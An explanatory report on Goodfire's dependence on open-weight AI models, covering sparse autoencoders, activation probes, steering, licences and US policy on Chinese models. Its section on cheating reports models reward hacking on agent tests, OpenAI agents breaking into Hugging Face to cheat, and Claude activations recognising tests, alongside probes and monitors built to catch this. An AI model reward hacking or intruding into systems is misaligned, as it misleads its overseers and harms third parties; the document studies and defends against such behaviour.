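# Goodfire's dependence on open-weight AI models

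## What access to a model's weights means and why Goodfire's methods need it

Goodfire is a San Francisco company that works on interpretability, which means explaining what an AI model does from the computations inside it. Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded it in June 2024, according to Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm. Ho, the chief executive, had founded a recruiting startup, and McGrath, the chief scientist, had started DeepMind's interpretability team. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also names a public purpose. Lightspeed Venture Partners led its first funding round, of $7 million. Menlo Ventures led a $50 million round in April 2025, and the investors included Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. In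 February 2026 B Capital led a $150 million round at a valuation of $1.25 billion, which Goodfire announced in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*.

A trained AI model is a large collection of numbers, its weights. Whoever holds the weights can run the model, inspect it and alter it. As the model processes text, it computes many intermediate numbers, its activations, which change with every word. Goodfire's methods work on both. The developers of most frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time) keep the weights and activations private and sell only the output, so their models are called "closed". Other developers release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download. Goodfire built its first products on one open-weight family, Meta's Llama, and its best-known research release on another model, DeepSeek's R1. More recently it has built monitors for Kimi K3.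 Already at the time of its first funding round, the company aimed to support the largest open-weight models available, according to VentureBeat's *Goodfire raises $7M for its brain surgery-like AI observability platform*.

### Five levels of access

Most people who use a model get only text from it, either through an app or through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. With text alone, a researcher can send thousands of prompts, look for patterns in the answers, and ask the model why it answered as it did. But the researcher can't check that explanation against the computation that produced the answer.

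Some APIs also return output probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each one, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, which a standard formula converts into a probability. The probabilities show how likely the model was to write something else. This level of access is useful even to an interpretability company. In June 2026 Goodfire published a post on using logits to monitor for "evaluation awareness", a model's recognition that someone is testing it.

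Access to activations reaches further into the model. A researcher may only be able to read the activations, or may also be able to change them mid-run and let the model continue from the changed values.

Holding the full weights gives all of this at once. The holder can also retrain the model, trace how any internal value affects the output, and study the weights directly, without running any text through the model.

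The fullest level of access includes the weights, the training data, the training recipe and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Few developers publish all this. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, does so for its Olmo models, and in September 2026 it described what Goodfire had done with them. Olmo's preference training, a stage that used pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, improved the model overall but also made it more willing to answer harmful requests, such as those presented as fiction. Goodfire traced part of this change to individual pairs in which the preferred response favoured compliance, then tested targeted changes to the data. It also found a shift nobody would have thought to test for, a greater willingness to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. With only the finished weights, Goodfire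 could have measured the increased willingness to answer harmful requests but would have had to guess at the cause.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Activations are hard to read directly because a language model produces thousands of numbers for each token at each layer, and any one of them may not correspond to anything a person would recognise. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much smaller network that rewrites these numbers as a few active "features" from a large set. Each feature is a direction in activation space that tends to correspond to a recognisable concept.

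Write x for the activations at one point in the model. The SAE first computes the features f, then tries to rebuild x from them:

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

W_e and W_d are tables of numbers, the encoder and the decoder, b_e and b_d are fixed offsets, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. Training adjusts all of these to make the following quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

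The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the features, so every active feature increases the loss, and λ sets how heavily this term counts. This penalty makes the SAE describe each activation with only a few features.

Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (September 2024) describes how the company trained an SAE. The team ran a large set of real chatbot conversations through Llama-3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, and saved the layer 19 activations for every token. It then shuffled the activations and trained the SAE on them. To name the features, the team collected passages that activated each one and asked Claude what they had in common. Claude could be a closed model because this step needed only its text output, but every other step required Llama to be open to the team. The SAE also fits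 only the layer it was trained on, so the team would have to collect activations again for a new model.

As a toy example, suppose the activation is x = (3, 1) and the SAE has a single feature with encoder (1, 0), encoder offset −1, decoder (1, 0) and no decoder offset. The feature's value is 1×3 + 0×1 − 1 = 2, so the reconstruction is 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0). This differs from the activation by (1, 1), so the squared error is 1² + 1² = 2 and the total loss is 2 + 2λ.

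Steering means changing a model's output by changing its activations while it runs. Steering by +4 raises the feature from 2 to 6, and the decoder then gives (6, 0). Goodfire's procedure adds back the part the SAE missed, (1, 1), so that the edit changes nothing else. This gives (7, 1), and the model continues as if it had computed that itself.

Suppose this model can output only two words. Its logit for "ahoy" is the first activation, and its logit for "hello" is four times the second. Before steering, the logits are 3 and 4, and the model writes "hello". After steering, they are 7 and 4, and it most likely writes "ahoy". A customer of a text API sees only the resulting word, not the activations of 3 and 1, the feature value of 2 or the steered value of 7, and cannot add the 4 that steers the model.

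Output probabilities would give the customer more information, though not enough to determine the feature's value. The customer would see that "hello" had a 73% chance before steering and could infer that its logit was higher by 1. But activations of (7, 2) or (−1, 0) would have given exactly the same probabilities, with feature values of 6 and 0 respectively. The same output is compatible with the feature being strongly on, weakly on or off, which is the basic reason Goodfire can't run its methods from outside the model.

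Steering a real model is less predictable than the toy example. In December 2024, Goodfire asked Llama 3.3 70B about the Andromeda galaxy while turning up a feature for pirate speech, an experiment described in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*. The answers were fully in pirate style at a strength of about 0.5. At 0.6 most of the facts were still right, at 1 many were wrong, and at 1.4 all of them were, although the language model grading the answers still gave high marks. A customer with only text access can get pirate speech by asking for it, so steering is worthwhile only if it offers finer control. Goodfire also found that some features steer reliably while others that look similar do almost nothing, and that SAEs capture only a fraction of what the model computes.

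### Activation probes

An activation probe is simpler. It multiplies each activation by a number, adds up the results, and raises a flag if the total passes a threshold. Researchers usually choose the multipliers by collecting labelled examples and fitting a logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, to the activations at one layer. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) treats this method as the baseline.

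The difference-in-means method needs even less. It averages the activations from texts in which the model cheats and subtracts the average from texts in which it doesn't. For example, if two cheating texts give (5, 1) and (3, 3), and two honest ones give (0, 1) and (2, 3), the averages are (4, 2) and (1, 2). The difference, (3, 0), is the direction that separates the groups. The probe scores an activation by multiplying it by this direction, and a natural threshold is the score of the point midway between the averages, 7.5. The earlier activation (3, 1) scores 9, so the probe flags it. Adding a multiple of this direction to the activations can also steer the model.

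Bau Lab's *Tutorial* cautions that a probe can find information the model never uses. To find out whether the model uses a direction, a researcher has to change that direction and watch the output, which requires the stronger kind of access.

Probes are attractive mainly because they are cheap. The model computes its activations anyway, whereas having a second language model read every conversation can double the cost of running the first. Goodfire tested probes with the Japanese company Rakuten for detecting personal information in text handled by Rakuten's AI agents. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports that probes did about as well as language models acting as judges, for far less money. Someone with access only to the text could therefore have done this task at a higher price, so the main benefit of access to the model's internals was the lower cost.

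### The least access each method needs

| Method | Least access | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A second model judging the output | Text | It reads what any user reads |
| Monitoring logits | Output probabilities | It needs the scores of words the model did not write |
| Activation probe | Reading activations | The score is a sum over them |
| Training an SAE | Reading activations in bulk | It needs them for a large body of text |
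| Steering | Changing activations during a run | The model must continue from the edited values |
| Gradient attribution | Weights, or a host that does the calculation | It works backwards from the output through the layers |
| Tracing a neuron's wiring | The relevant weights | What a neuron adds to the model is written in them |
| Tracing behaviour to training examples | Weights, data and checkpoints | It compares the model before and after training on known data |

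Goodfire's first tool used gradient attribution to suggest features to steer. It calculated how much a small change in each feature would have raised the logit of the word the model chose, compared with the average logit, and listed the features with the largest effect.

The row on neurons has become more important lately, because some of Goodfire's researchers now doubt that SAEs are necessary. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a Goodfire essay by Cammarata, argues that the field turned to SAEs because it misread early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together, and that researchers can study the network's own neurons instead. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons in language models are sparse and that short descriptions can capture what they do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and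 Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, also supports using neurons. It found that they work about as well as trained tools for steering open-weight models, though they are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

If this line of work holds up, Goodfire will spend less effort on training SAEs, but it won't need less access to the weights. This is because each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's running state, scaled by how active the neuron is, and that list is a column of the weights. Probes will probably keep working whether or not this line of work holds up. Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, said in *Thinking in Silico*, on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that simple weighted sums can still pick out features, even though he thinks it is wrong to picture a model as a bag of separate concepts.

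### Internals without open weights

A closed developer could give customers access to a model's internals without releasing its weights, though so far such access has come with open weights. The developer could add two functions to its API, one that returns the activations at a chosen layer and one that adds a list of numbers to them. Customers could then train SAEs, run probes and steer the model.

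Ember, the hosted service that Goodfire launched in December 2024, worked much like this for customers. The customer picked a feature and a value, and Goodfire's servers ran the altered Llama model. Although Llama's weights were public, customers could use only what Goodfire chose to expose through Ember. Goodfire removed about 30% of the features from its SAE for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5% from the one for Llama 3.3 70B, mostly to keep out harmful content, though the counts include features that never activated. It has since withdrawn the service. Academic researchers can also use the National Deep Inference Fabric, where users of *lmprobe*, a software package on PyPI, can probe large models without their own graphics processors.

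In practice, most users of an open-weight model have access only to its text. A company that downloads the model and sells text from it can read every activation on its servers and run a probe on every conversation, but its customers can't. Those customers could download the weights too, but the largest models are hard to run. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting activations from a model with a trillion weights, where size was among the main difficulties.

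Developers of closed models do interpretability research on their own models without releasing the weights. At Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They used the pair to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. Outsiders can do such work on a closed model only if the developer invites them. Goodfire may do so under OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, a November 2026 scheme in which outside researchers work on site.

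Goodfire's methods require access to a model's internals, and open weights are one way to get it. Their advantage is that once Goodfire has a copy, no host can cut off its access.

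## The open models Goodfire has used, from Llama to Kimi K3

Goodfire keeps needing new open-weight models because newer ones soon overtake those it has downloaded. If Meta stopped releasing Llama models, the effect on Goodfire's work would depend on whether it needed Meta's models in particular or could use a capable open-weight model from any other developer.

Goodfire has six models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. They are for interpreting models from five developers, including OpenAI, which has released some open-weight models. Goodfire's later research adds at least four more.

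| Date | Model | Developer | Goodfire's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Llama 3 8B | Meta | SAE and public demo |
| December 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | Ember, then downloadable SAEs |
| February 2025 | Evo 2, a model of DNA | Arc Institute | Study of its features |
| April 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | Two downloadable SAEs |
| May 2025 | SDXL-Turbo, an image generator | Stability AI | Downloadable SAE |
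| August 2025 | gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | SAE for a hackathon |
| February 2026 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | SAE and live steering |
| June 2026 | Llama and Olmo models | Meta, Ai2 | Predicting the effects of training data |
| September 2026 | Kimi K3, GLM 5.2, Qwen 3.8 Max | Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba | Probes for cheating |
| October 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Monitors sold through Baseten |

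### Llama and Ember

Goodfire's first release was a chat window in which users could turn the features of Llama 3 8B up and down. Goodfire trained the SAE for it on a collection of a million real chatbot conversations, after trying ordinary web text and several mixtures, which produced interesting features that were less useful for steering a chatbot. It guessed that many of the features that control a chat model's style are active on the special markers that divide a conversation into turns, which web text doesn't contain.

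Ember gave developers the same controls and added the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. Its early users included Rakuten, Apollo Research (an AI safety group) and Haize Labs (a company that tests models for weaknesses). Goodfire demonstrated a defence against jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. When the features associated with a jailbreak became active, the program turned up the model's refusal feature. In another demonstration, a simple decision tree classified the sentiment of financial text with 75% accuracy using three features: "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion".

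In January 2025 Goodfire released the SAEs behind Ember for anyone to download. One reads layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and the other reads layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* reports about 91 active features per token for the 8B model's SAE and about 121 for the 70B model's.

These SAEs had known limits. Goodfire found that steering works best with a narrow, very sparse SAE near the middle of the model, while classification probably works better with a wide one nearer the start or the end, so a single SAE is a compromise. Suppressing a behaviour was also harder than producing it, because several features often respond to much the same text. Turning up one of them is usually enough to produce the behaviour, but the user may have to turn all of them down to stop it.

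Goodfire did not think publishing the SAEs would meaningfully affect risks such as biological weapons or mass persuasion, since "the base model does not seem sufficiently capable for that". It also removed harmful features from the published versions, though safety researchers could ask for the full ones.

The argument was reasonable for Llama 3.3, but it weakens as open models become more capable. Removing features also adds little protection, because anyone with the weights can train an SAE without removing anything. Goodfire promised to develop safety evaluations as it moved to larger models. Its Hugging Face page has no SAE for any Kimi model, which could reflect caution or a wish to keep a valuable product private.

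By April 2025 Goodfire described Ember as a general platform for many kinds of models, with the Llama service as an early application. By February 2026 it had retired the public demo and the API. Ember's users could no longer edit features through Goodfire, but anyone with a copy of Llama can still use the downloaded SAEs. The retirement therefore hurt users who relied on Goodfire's hosting more than it hurt Goodfire, which by then was working on a model more than ten times the size of Llama 3.3 70B.

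### DeepSeek R1

R1 is a reasoning model, so it writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. It has 671 billion weights, nearly ten times as many as the larger of Ember's two Llamas. In April 2025 Goodfire released two SAEs for it, one trained on reasoning problems that Goodfire had assembled and the other on a public set of mathematical problems. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes them as the first public SAEs for a true reasoning model, or for any model of that size. The SAEs contained features for behaviours typical of reasoning models, such as backtracking, where the model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another.

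Goodfire could steer Llama by changing its activations from the first word of the response, but steering R1 only worked after the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…".

Goodfire thinks that R1 treats these words as part of the prompt. More than 95% of its English chains of thought begin with "Okay,", so the opening carries almost no information about the particular answer. Language models also tend to have a few tokens with unusually large activations at the start of a response, but in R1 these appeared towards the end of the habitual opening, as though the response proper began there. Goodfire hadn't tested this explanation systematically.

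R1 also responded unusually when Goodfire steered a feature too strongly. An ordinary model fixates on the feature's concept and then becomes incoherent. With some features, R1 first returned to its original behaviour and became incoherent only when Goodfire steered harder. Goodfire suggested that reasoning models learn to notice when they are confused and correct themselves. If so, steering may be a less reliable way to suppress traits such as dishonesty in these models, because they may work around the change.

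R1's weights were free to download, but few people could run the model. At one byte per weight, it takes up 671 gigabytes. A standard server with eight 80-gigabyte chips has 640, so the model doesn't fit, even before counting the memory needed for the text being processed. Goodfire wrote its own software to run R1. For researchers who couldn't do the same, it published databases of the passages that activated each feature most strongly. These showed what a feature responded to, but didn't let researchers steer the model.

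### Training data from Ai2

Goodfire needed only the weights for its work on R1, but its research on how training data changes a model also required the data. Ai2's September 2026 account of the work with Olmo describes research that Goodfire had published in June. That research covered much more than the examples of harmful requests and fan fiction.

The method predicts, before training, what a model will learn from a set of preference pairs. Goodfire runs the preferred and rejected responses through a model fitted with an SAE and looks for features that are significantly more active in one group than the other. If a flattery feature is more active in the preferred responses, training will probably make the model more flattering. The main test used Dolci, Ai2's public set of about 260,000 pairs. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in what the models learned (an R² of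 0.9), according to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, the paper behind this work, explain how an unwanted trait gets in and how to keep it out. They start from a standard result about training with a reward:

π\*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Here π₀(y|x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x before training, and π\* is the probability after ideal training. The reward is r, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. Because the reward is a single number, it mixes the qualities the developer wanted with any others that happened to accompany them.

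Suppose a model is equally likely to give two equally helpful answers, one of which mentions goblins. If the people who rated the training examples liked goblins, that answer might earn one extra point of reward. With β = 1, training multiplies its odds by e, about 2.7, which raises its probability from 50% to 73%. If a feature detects goblins, the developer can subtract a point whenever it is active, and the probability stays at 50%.

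Changing the reward is one of four remedies the paper compares. Another is to remove the offending data. The developer can also add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted trait, so that the model learns to link the trait to the instruction and drops it when the instruction is gone. The fourth is to steer the model towards the trait during training, so that the steering supplies the trait and the model learns less of it.

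Bhalla and colleagues tested all four by deliberately spoiling the training data of Llama 3.1 8B. They rewrote the responses to 5% of the prompts in one training stage and created new preference pairs for 5% of the prompts in the next, to teach the model traits such as overconfidence, formality and a habit of mentioning goblins. The model then mentioned goblins in about half of its responses, including those on unrelated subjects. The remedies substantially reduced the traits, although removing individual tokens was less reliable for traits spread thinly across a whole response.

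Traits already in the real data were sometimes harder to remove. Goodfire could keep the models from becoming more willing to answer harmful requests while preserving a similar gain in general performance. But training on Dolci also taught models to give web links on sensitive subjects, nearly all of them invented, and the remedies only partly reduced this. The remedies also didn't fully stop the models from praising users who asked profound-sounding nonsense about physics.

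In a separate experiment on an older model, OLMo 2 7B, Goodfire used a probe to find the pairs responsible for harmful compliance. Removing those pairs and retraining reduced the behaviour by 63%. Swapping their preferred and rejected labels instead reduced it by 78%, which suggests that many of the pairs had been labelled the wrong way round. Once Goodfire had trained the probe, the method cost a tenth as much as the alternatives, which included asking a language model to judge the data.

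Goodfire comes closest to relying on one supplier, Ai2, in this research. Leon Bergen, a Goodfire researcher, told Ai2 that because the Olmo pipeline is reproducible end to end, the team could change one component and measure the effect against the official checkpoints. Olmo's weights were easier to replace than Ai2's data. Many of the case studies used Llama models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, months after Ember had closed, but the preference data for them came from Ai2's Dolci or Tulu 3 datasets. If Ai2 stopped publishing, Goodfire would still have plenty of models but few realistic training sets to study with them.

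### Cheating and the Kimi K3 monitors

In September 2026 Goodfire turned to reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without doing what the task's author wanted. Its paper *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) examines Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, three of the most capable open models, on three common tests of AI agents. The models reward hacked in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and the test.

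These rates depend on a broad definition. Goodfire's examples include copying a solution from memory after being told to solve the problem independently, which most people would call cheating. They also include recognising that the task is a test and reasoning about its hidden checks, which is suspicious but can precede an honest solution.

To find an internal sign of this behaviour, Goodfire wrote simple synthetic code examples and used the difference-in-means method. It then searched ordinary internet text for the passages that best matched the resulting direction. One was about computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests. Another described a program that was meant to turn aerial photographs into maps and back, but hid information in the map so that it could recreate the photograph. Neither passage is much like the synthetic code, so the direction seems to capture the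 general idea of gaming a measure.

Probes built on this signal generalised well beyond their training data. They also caught cases that a second language model missed when it read the chain of thought. A developer could use them to stop a run while the model is cheating, or to find tasks that are impossible to complete honestly and fix them before further training.

In both internet passages, the author describes someone else's trick. A probe that responds to such text may also respond when a model is discussing cheating or deciding against it. The passages alone are therefore not enough to support Goodfire's claim that models "know" they are cheating.

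The study opens with an incident from July, when hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation. Goodfire ran its measurements on the three open models, whose activations it could read.

In October 2026 Goodfire began selling monitors through Baseten, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. Hugging Face lists Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 among the models that Baseten offers. On Kimi K3, the monitor for malicious hacking caught 93% of malicious sessions and flagged 5.5% of harmless ones. The monitor costs about $185 per million exchanges.

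How useful that is depends on how common malicious sessions are. If 100 out of 10,000 sessions are malicious, the monitor catches 93 of them and also flags about 545 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only about one flag in seven is correct. That's too many false alarms for automatic blocking, but the monitor could still select sessions for a slower, more expensive check.

The arrangement with Baseten means Goodfire now depends on a host that will let it read activations, as well as on a developer that releases the weights.

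### The cost of switching models

Goodfire has to train a new SAE for every model it works with. Tens of millions of tokens can be enough to train a useful SAE for a small model. For Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion weights, Goodfire collected the activations for 3 billion tokens at a single layer. The compressed activations took up about 33 terabytes.

At 100 tokens per second, the job would have taken about a year. Goodfire modified SGLang, an open-source program for running large models, and reached 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight chips. At that speed, the job takes about 60 hours on one machine, or six hours on ten machines. The resulting sparse autoencoder (SAE) could steer Kimi's chain of thought while the model was writing it.

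Much of the engineering should carry over to the next model. Kimi's calculations are split across eight chips, and Goodfire chose to read the activations at a point where the chips had already combined their results, so it didn't have to combine them itself. Other models that run on SGLang have similar points. Goodfire's findings about steering carry over less well, as its work with R1 showed.

Probes take far less compute to refit. A thousand labelled examples of a thousand tokens each come to a million tokens, which one machine could process in a little over a minute at 14,000 tokens per second. Goodfire can also reuse the examples, since they are only text. Testing takes more work. A monitor that catches 93% of malicious sessions on Kimi K3 might do better or worse on its successor, and Goodfire would have to measure the rate again before selling the monitor for the new model.

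Goodfire depends more on a particular model when its product is a large set of labelled features, as Ember was, than when its product is a probe. Its recent emphasis on probes makes it easier to switch to another developer's models, whether or not that was the reason for it.

### Silico and customers' own models

Ember's customers had to use Llama, but customers of Silico, the platform Goodfire sells now, can bring their own models and data, so Silico relies less on Goodfire's choice of model. MIT Technology Review's *This startup's new mechanistic interpretability tool lets you debug LLMs* (30 April 2026) describes Silico as a tool that lets researchers and engineers look inside a model and adjust it during training.

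Silico includes an AI agent that takes a customer's research goal, plans experiments, runs them across several machines and returns results the customer can inspect, according to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*. The agent can use probes, SAEs, tests of cause and effect, and methods for tracing behaviour to training data. Goodfire has also developed a way to use probes as a source of reward during training, and in February 2026 it published research that applied this method to hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact.

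Genomics and materials science are natural markets for this because companies and institutes in these fields train specialised models on their own data. Goodfire announced a partnership with the materials company Radical AI in July 2025 and a collaboration on genomic medicine that September. On Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, Goodfire's Myra Deng and Mark Bissell discussed how the same tools carry over from language models to genomics and medical imaging.

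A customer that holds the weights of its own model can give Goodfire full access without publishing them. This work depends on Meta, Moonshot AI or another developer releasing a model only if the customer built its own model on an open one. Many companies do this because training a language model from scratch costs far more, so a shortage of good open models would also affect Goodfire through these customers.

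## Licences and the supply of open models

Goodfire needs licences that let it build a business on open models, a supply of new models, and models good enough that customers want to run them. Of these, the licences have been the easiest to get. The supply is less certain, because most of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies and the US government has considered restricting them.

### The Llama 3.3 licence

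Most open-weight models come with a licence that sets conditions on their use. Meta's *Llama 3.3 Community License Agreement* (2024) covers the larger of Ember's two models and lets most companies use, copy, modify and distribute it without paying royalties. A company needs a separate licence, which Meta may refuse, if it and its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the model's release in December 2024. A company that passes 700 million later doesn't need one.

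Anyone who distributes Llama, or offers a product that contains it, must supply a copy of the licence agreement and prominently display the words "Built with Llama". Distributed copies must also include a file with Meta's copyright notice. If a company uses Llama or its outputs to train another AI model and then distributes that model, the new model's name must begin with "Llama".

Licensees must also follow Meta's acceptable-use policy, a separate document that forms part of the contract. If a licensee breaks any of the terms, Meta can end the agreement, and the licensee must then delete the model and stop using it. A licensee also loses its rights if it sues Meta claiming that Llama infringes the licensee's intellectual property.

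On the Hugging Face page for its Llama 3.3 SAE, Goodfire tells users that by using the SAE they agree to the Llama 3.3 licence, so even a researcher who downloads only the SAE accepts Meta's terms. The SAE's name, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50, begins with "Llama" and so fits the licence's naming rule for AI models, whether or not an SAE counts as one. Under the licence, Goodfire, not Meta, owns any derivative works Goodfire makes.

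DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a standard licence that allows commercial use, modification and resale. It mainly requires that copies keep the copyright and licence notice, and it has no user threshold, acceptable-use policy or naming rule. Goodfire's page for its R1 SAEs has no clause like the one for Llama.

### Charging for a steered Llama

The Llama 3.3 licence appears to allow Goodfire, if it reopened a service like Ember, to run a steered Llama 3.3 70B on its own servers and charge for each answer. In November 2024 Goodfire was a five-month-old startup, far below the user threshold. The licence covers modified versions, does not forbid charging and gives Meta no share of the revenue.

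Goodfire would have to display "Built with Llama" on its website, in the interface or in the documentation, and provide a copy of the Llama licence agreement. It would have to include the copyright file only if it gave customers copies of the model.

The naming rule is harder to apply because steering leaves the weights unchanged, so a steered Llama arguably isn't a new model. But the rule also covers using Llama to "otherwise improve" a model, so if Goodfire sold a version that talks like a pirate, "Llama Pirate" would be a safer name than "Pirate 70B". The acceptable-use policy would also apply to the service, which gives Goodfire a contractual reason to keep harmful features out of it.

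Under the licence for Meta's newest open model, Muse Spark Open, a company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue passes $20 million over 12 months, according to *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026). Goodfire is unlikely ever to have 700 million users, but it is worth $1.25 billion and could well pass $20 million in revenue. The licence also requires a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label and rules out military and critical infrastructure uses, so a power company that wanted a closely monitored model might have to choose a different one.

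Goodfire could have another company host Muse Spark Open, as it does for its Kimi K3 monitors. Baseten already offers the model and, as the seller, would need Meta's agreement rather than Goodfire needing it.

Open-weight licences vary, and some restrict commercial use, as Gillin notes in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (2026). For the models in Goodfire's study of cheating (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max), a limit on hosting would matter much more than a requirement to display the model's name, because Goodfire sells its monitors through a host. Moonshot's licence for the earlier Kimi K2 was mild. It added only one condition to the MIT licence, requiring products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. But a developer can change its terms with each release, as Meta did between Llama and Muse.

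### What a developer can take back

The Llama 3.3 licence has no end date, and Meta can end it only for a breach or under the clause on lawsuits. Meta could stop offering Llama to new users, but existing licensees could still pass on copies. In August 2026 Meta still offered the Llama models on its developer site.

However, no licence obliges a developer to release another model, so Goodfire has no such protection for the newer models it will need.

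### Meta's return to open weights

Meta released the first Llama in February 2023 and was for years the best-known US developer of open models. After Llama 4 was poorly received in 2025, Meta reorganised its AI work, and in April 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a closed model. Muse Spark 1.2 was also closed when it came out on 5 August. Five days later Meta released the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, and promised an open version of Muse Spark 1.2.

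In *Meta Reopens Its Models*, Patience (2026) writes that Glimmer's licence, Apache 2.0, is more permissive than any Llama licence, but argues that it is hard to plan around a supplier that has changed its licensing policy twice within six months. Meta has given its independent directors authority over the safety criteria for releases, which may make its policy steadier.

Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October, as it had promised. The model has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them for each token, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Meta gave it extra safety training before release, so it differs from the version in Meta's own products. It runs on SGLang, the program Goodfire modified to collect activations from Kimi, which should make it easier for Goodfire to adopt. It also fits on two Apple desktop computers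 with a terabyte of memory between them, so researchers could study it without a data centre.

Patience thinks publishing weights costs Meta less than it would cost its rivals, because Meta makes its money from advertising, while they sell access to their models. That is a reason to expect more releases. But open weights bring in no direct revenue, and Meta's free cash flow in the second quarter of 2026 was 91% lower than a year earlier.

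Few US models are comparable to Muse Spark Open. On JobBench, a test of AI agents, Meta reports a score of 61.8 for Muse Spark Open, 31.1 for Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling and 27.2 for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Chinese models did better than Muse Spark Open at coding. If Meta stopped releasing open models again, a US company that wanted a strong one would have few alternatives to Chinese models.

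Full training data is even scarcer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Goodfire needed such data for its work with Olmo.

### The US debate over Chinese models

In 2025 the US Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI developers to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. The White House considered an order that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared that regulation would slow innovation stopped both plans, according to Axios's *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). By June 2026 a government panel had approved blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration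 held off to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026).

The release of Kimi K3 in July revived the debate. Senior officials discussed sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on US cloud companies doing business with the developers of Chinese open models. OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for restrictions on national security grounds, while Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta argued that open models speed up innovation and help with cyber defence. The administration backed off and turned to making American models more competitive. This account comes from The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises New York Times reporting. If it is right, Anthropic, one of Goodfire's investors, lobbied for restrictions on the kind of model that Goodfire's monitors run on.

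In August the White House completed a voluntary framework under which developers cooperate with the government before releasing a model. The framework doesn't restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), but officials were still separately negotiating limits on the use of Chinese models. By mid-October the government had not blacklisted any Chinese developer for distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). It was relying on narrower measures, such as bans on government purchases, as Zhou describes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

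Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* points out that a general ban would be hard to enforce once people have downloaded the weights. But regulators could easily enforce it against Baseten, the US company that hosts Goodfire's monitors. A liability rule like the one considered in 2025 might lead Baseten to drop Chinese models. It might also make monitors easier to sell, since a host liable for breaches has more reason to look for them.

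### Whether reliance on Chinese developers is a problem

One strategic worry is that the success of China's open releases reinforces itself. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, argues that more users lead to improvements, which attract more users. By March 2026 people had built more than 100,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen family alone. Officials also worry about backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. A customer that sells to the US government may have to avoid Chinese models even if they are safe.

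Some of these concerns have good answers. A downloaded model runs on the user's own servers and needn't send anything to China. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that a ban would weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation, and compares it to US tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which have raised prices. Mark Zuckerberg also opposes restricting foreign open models, although his company competes with the Chinese developers (Nolan, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*, 2026).

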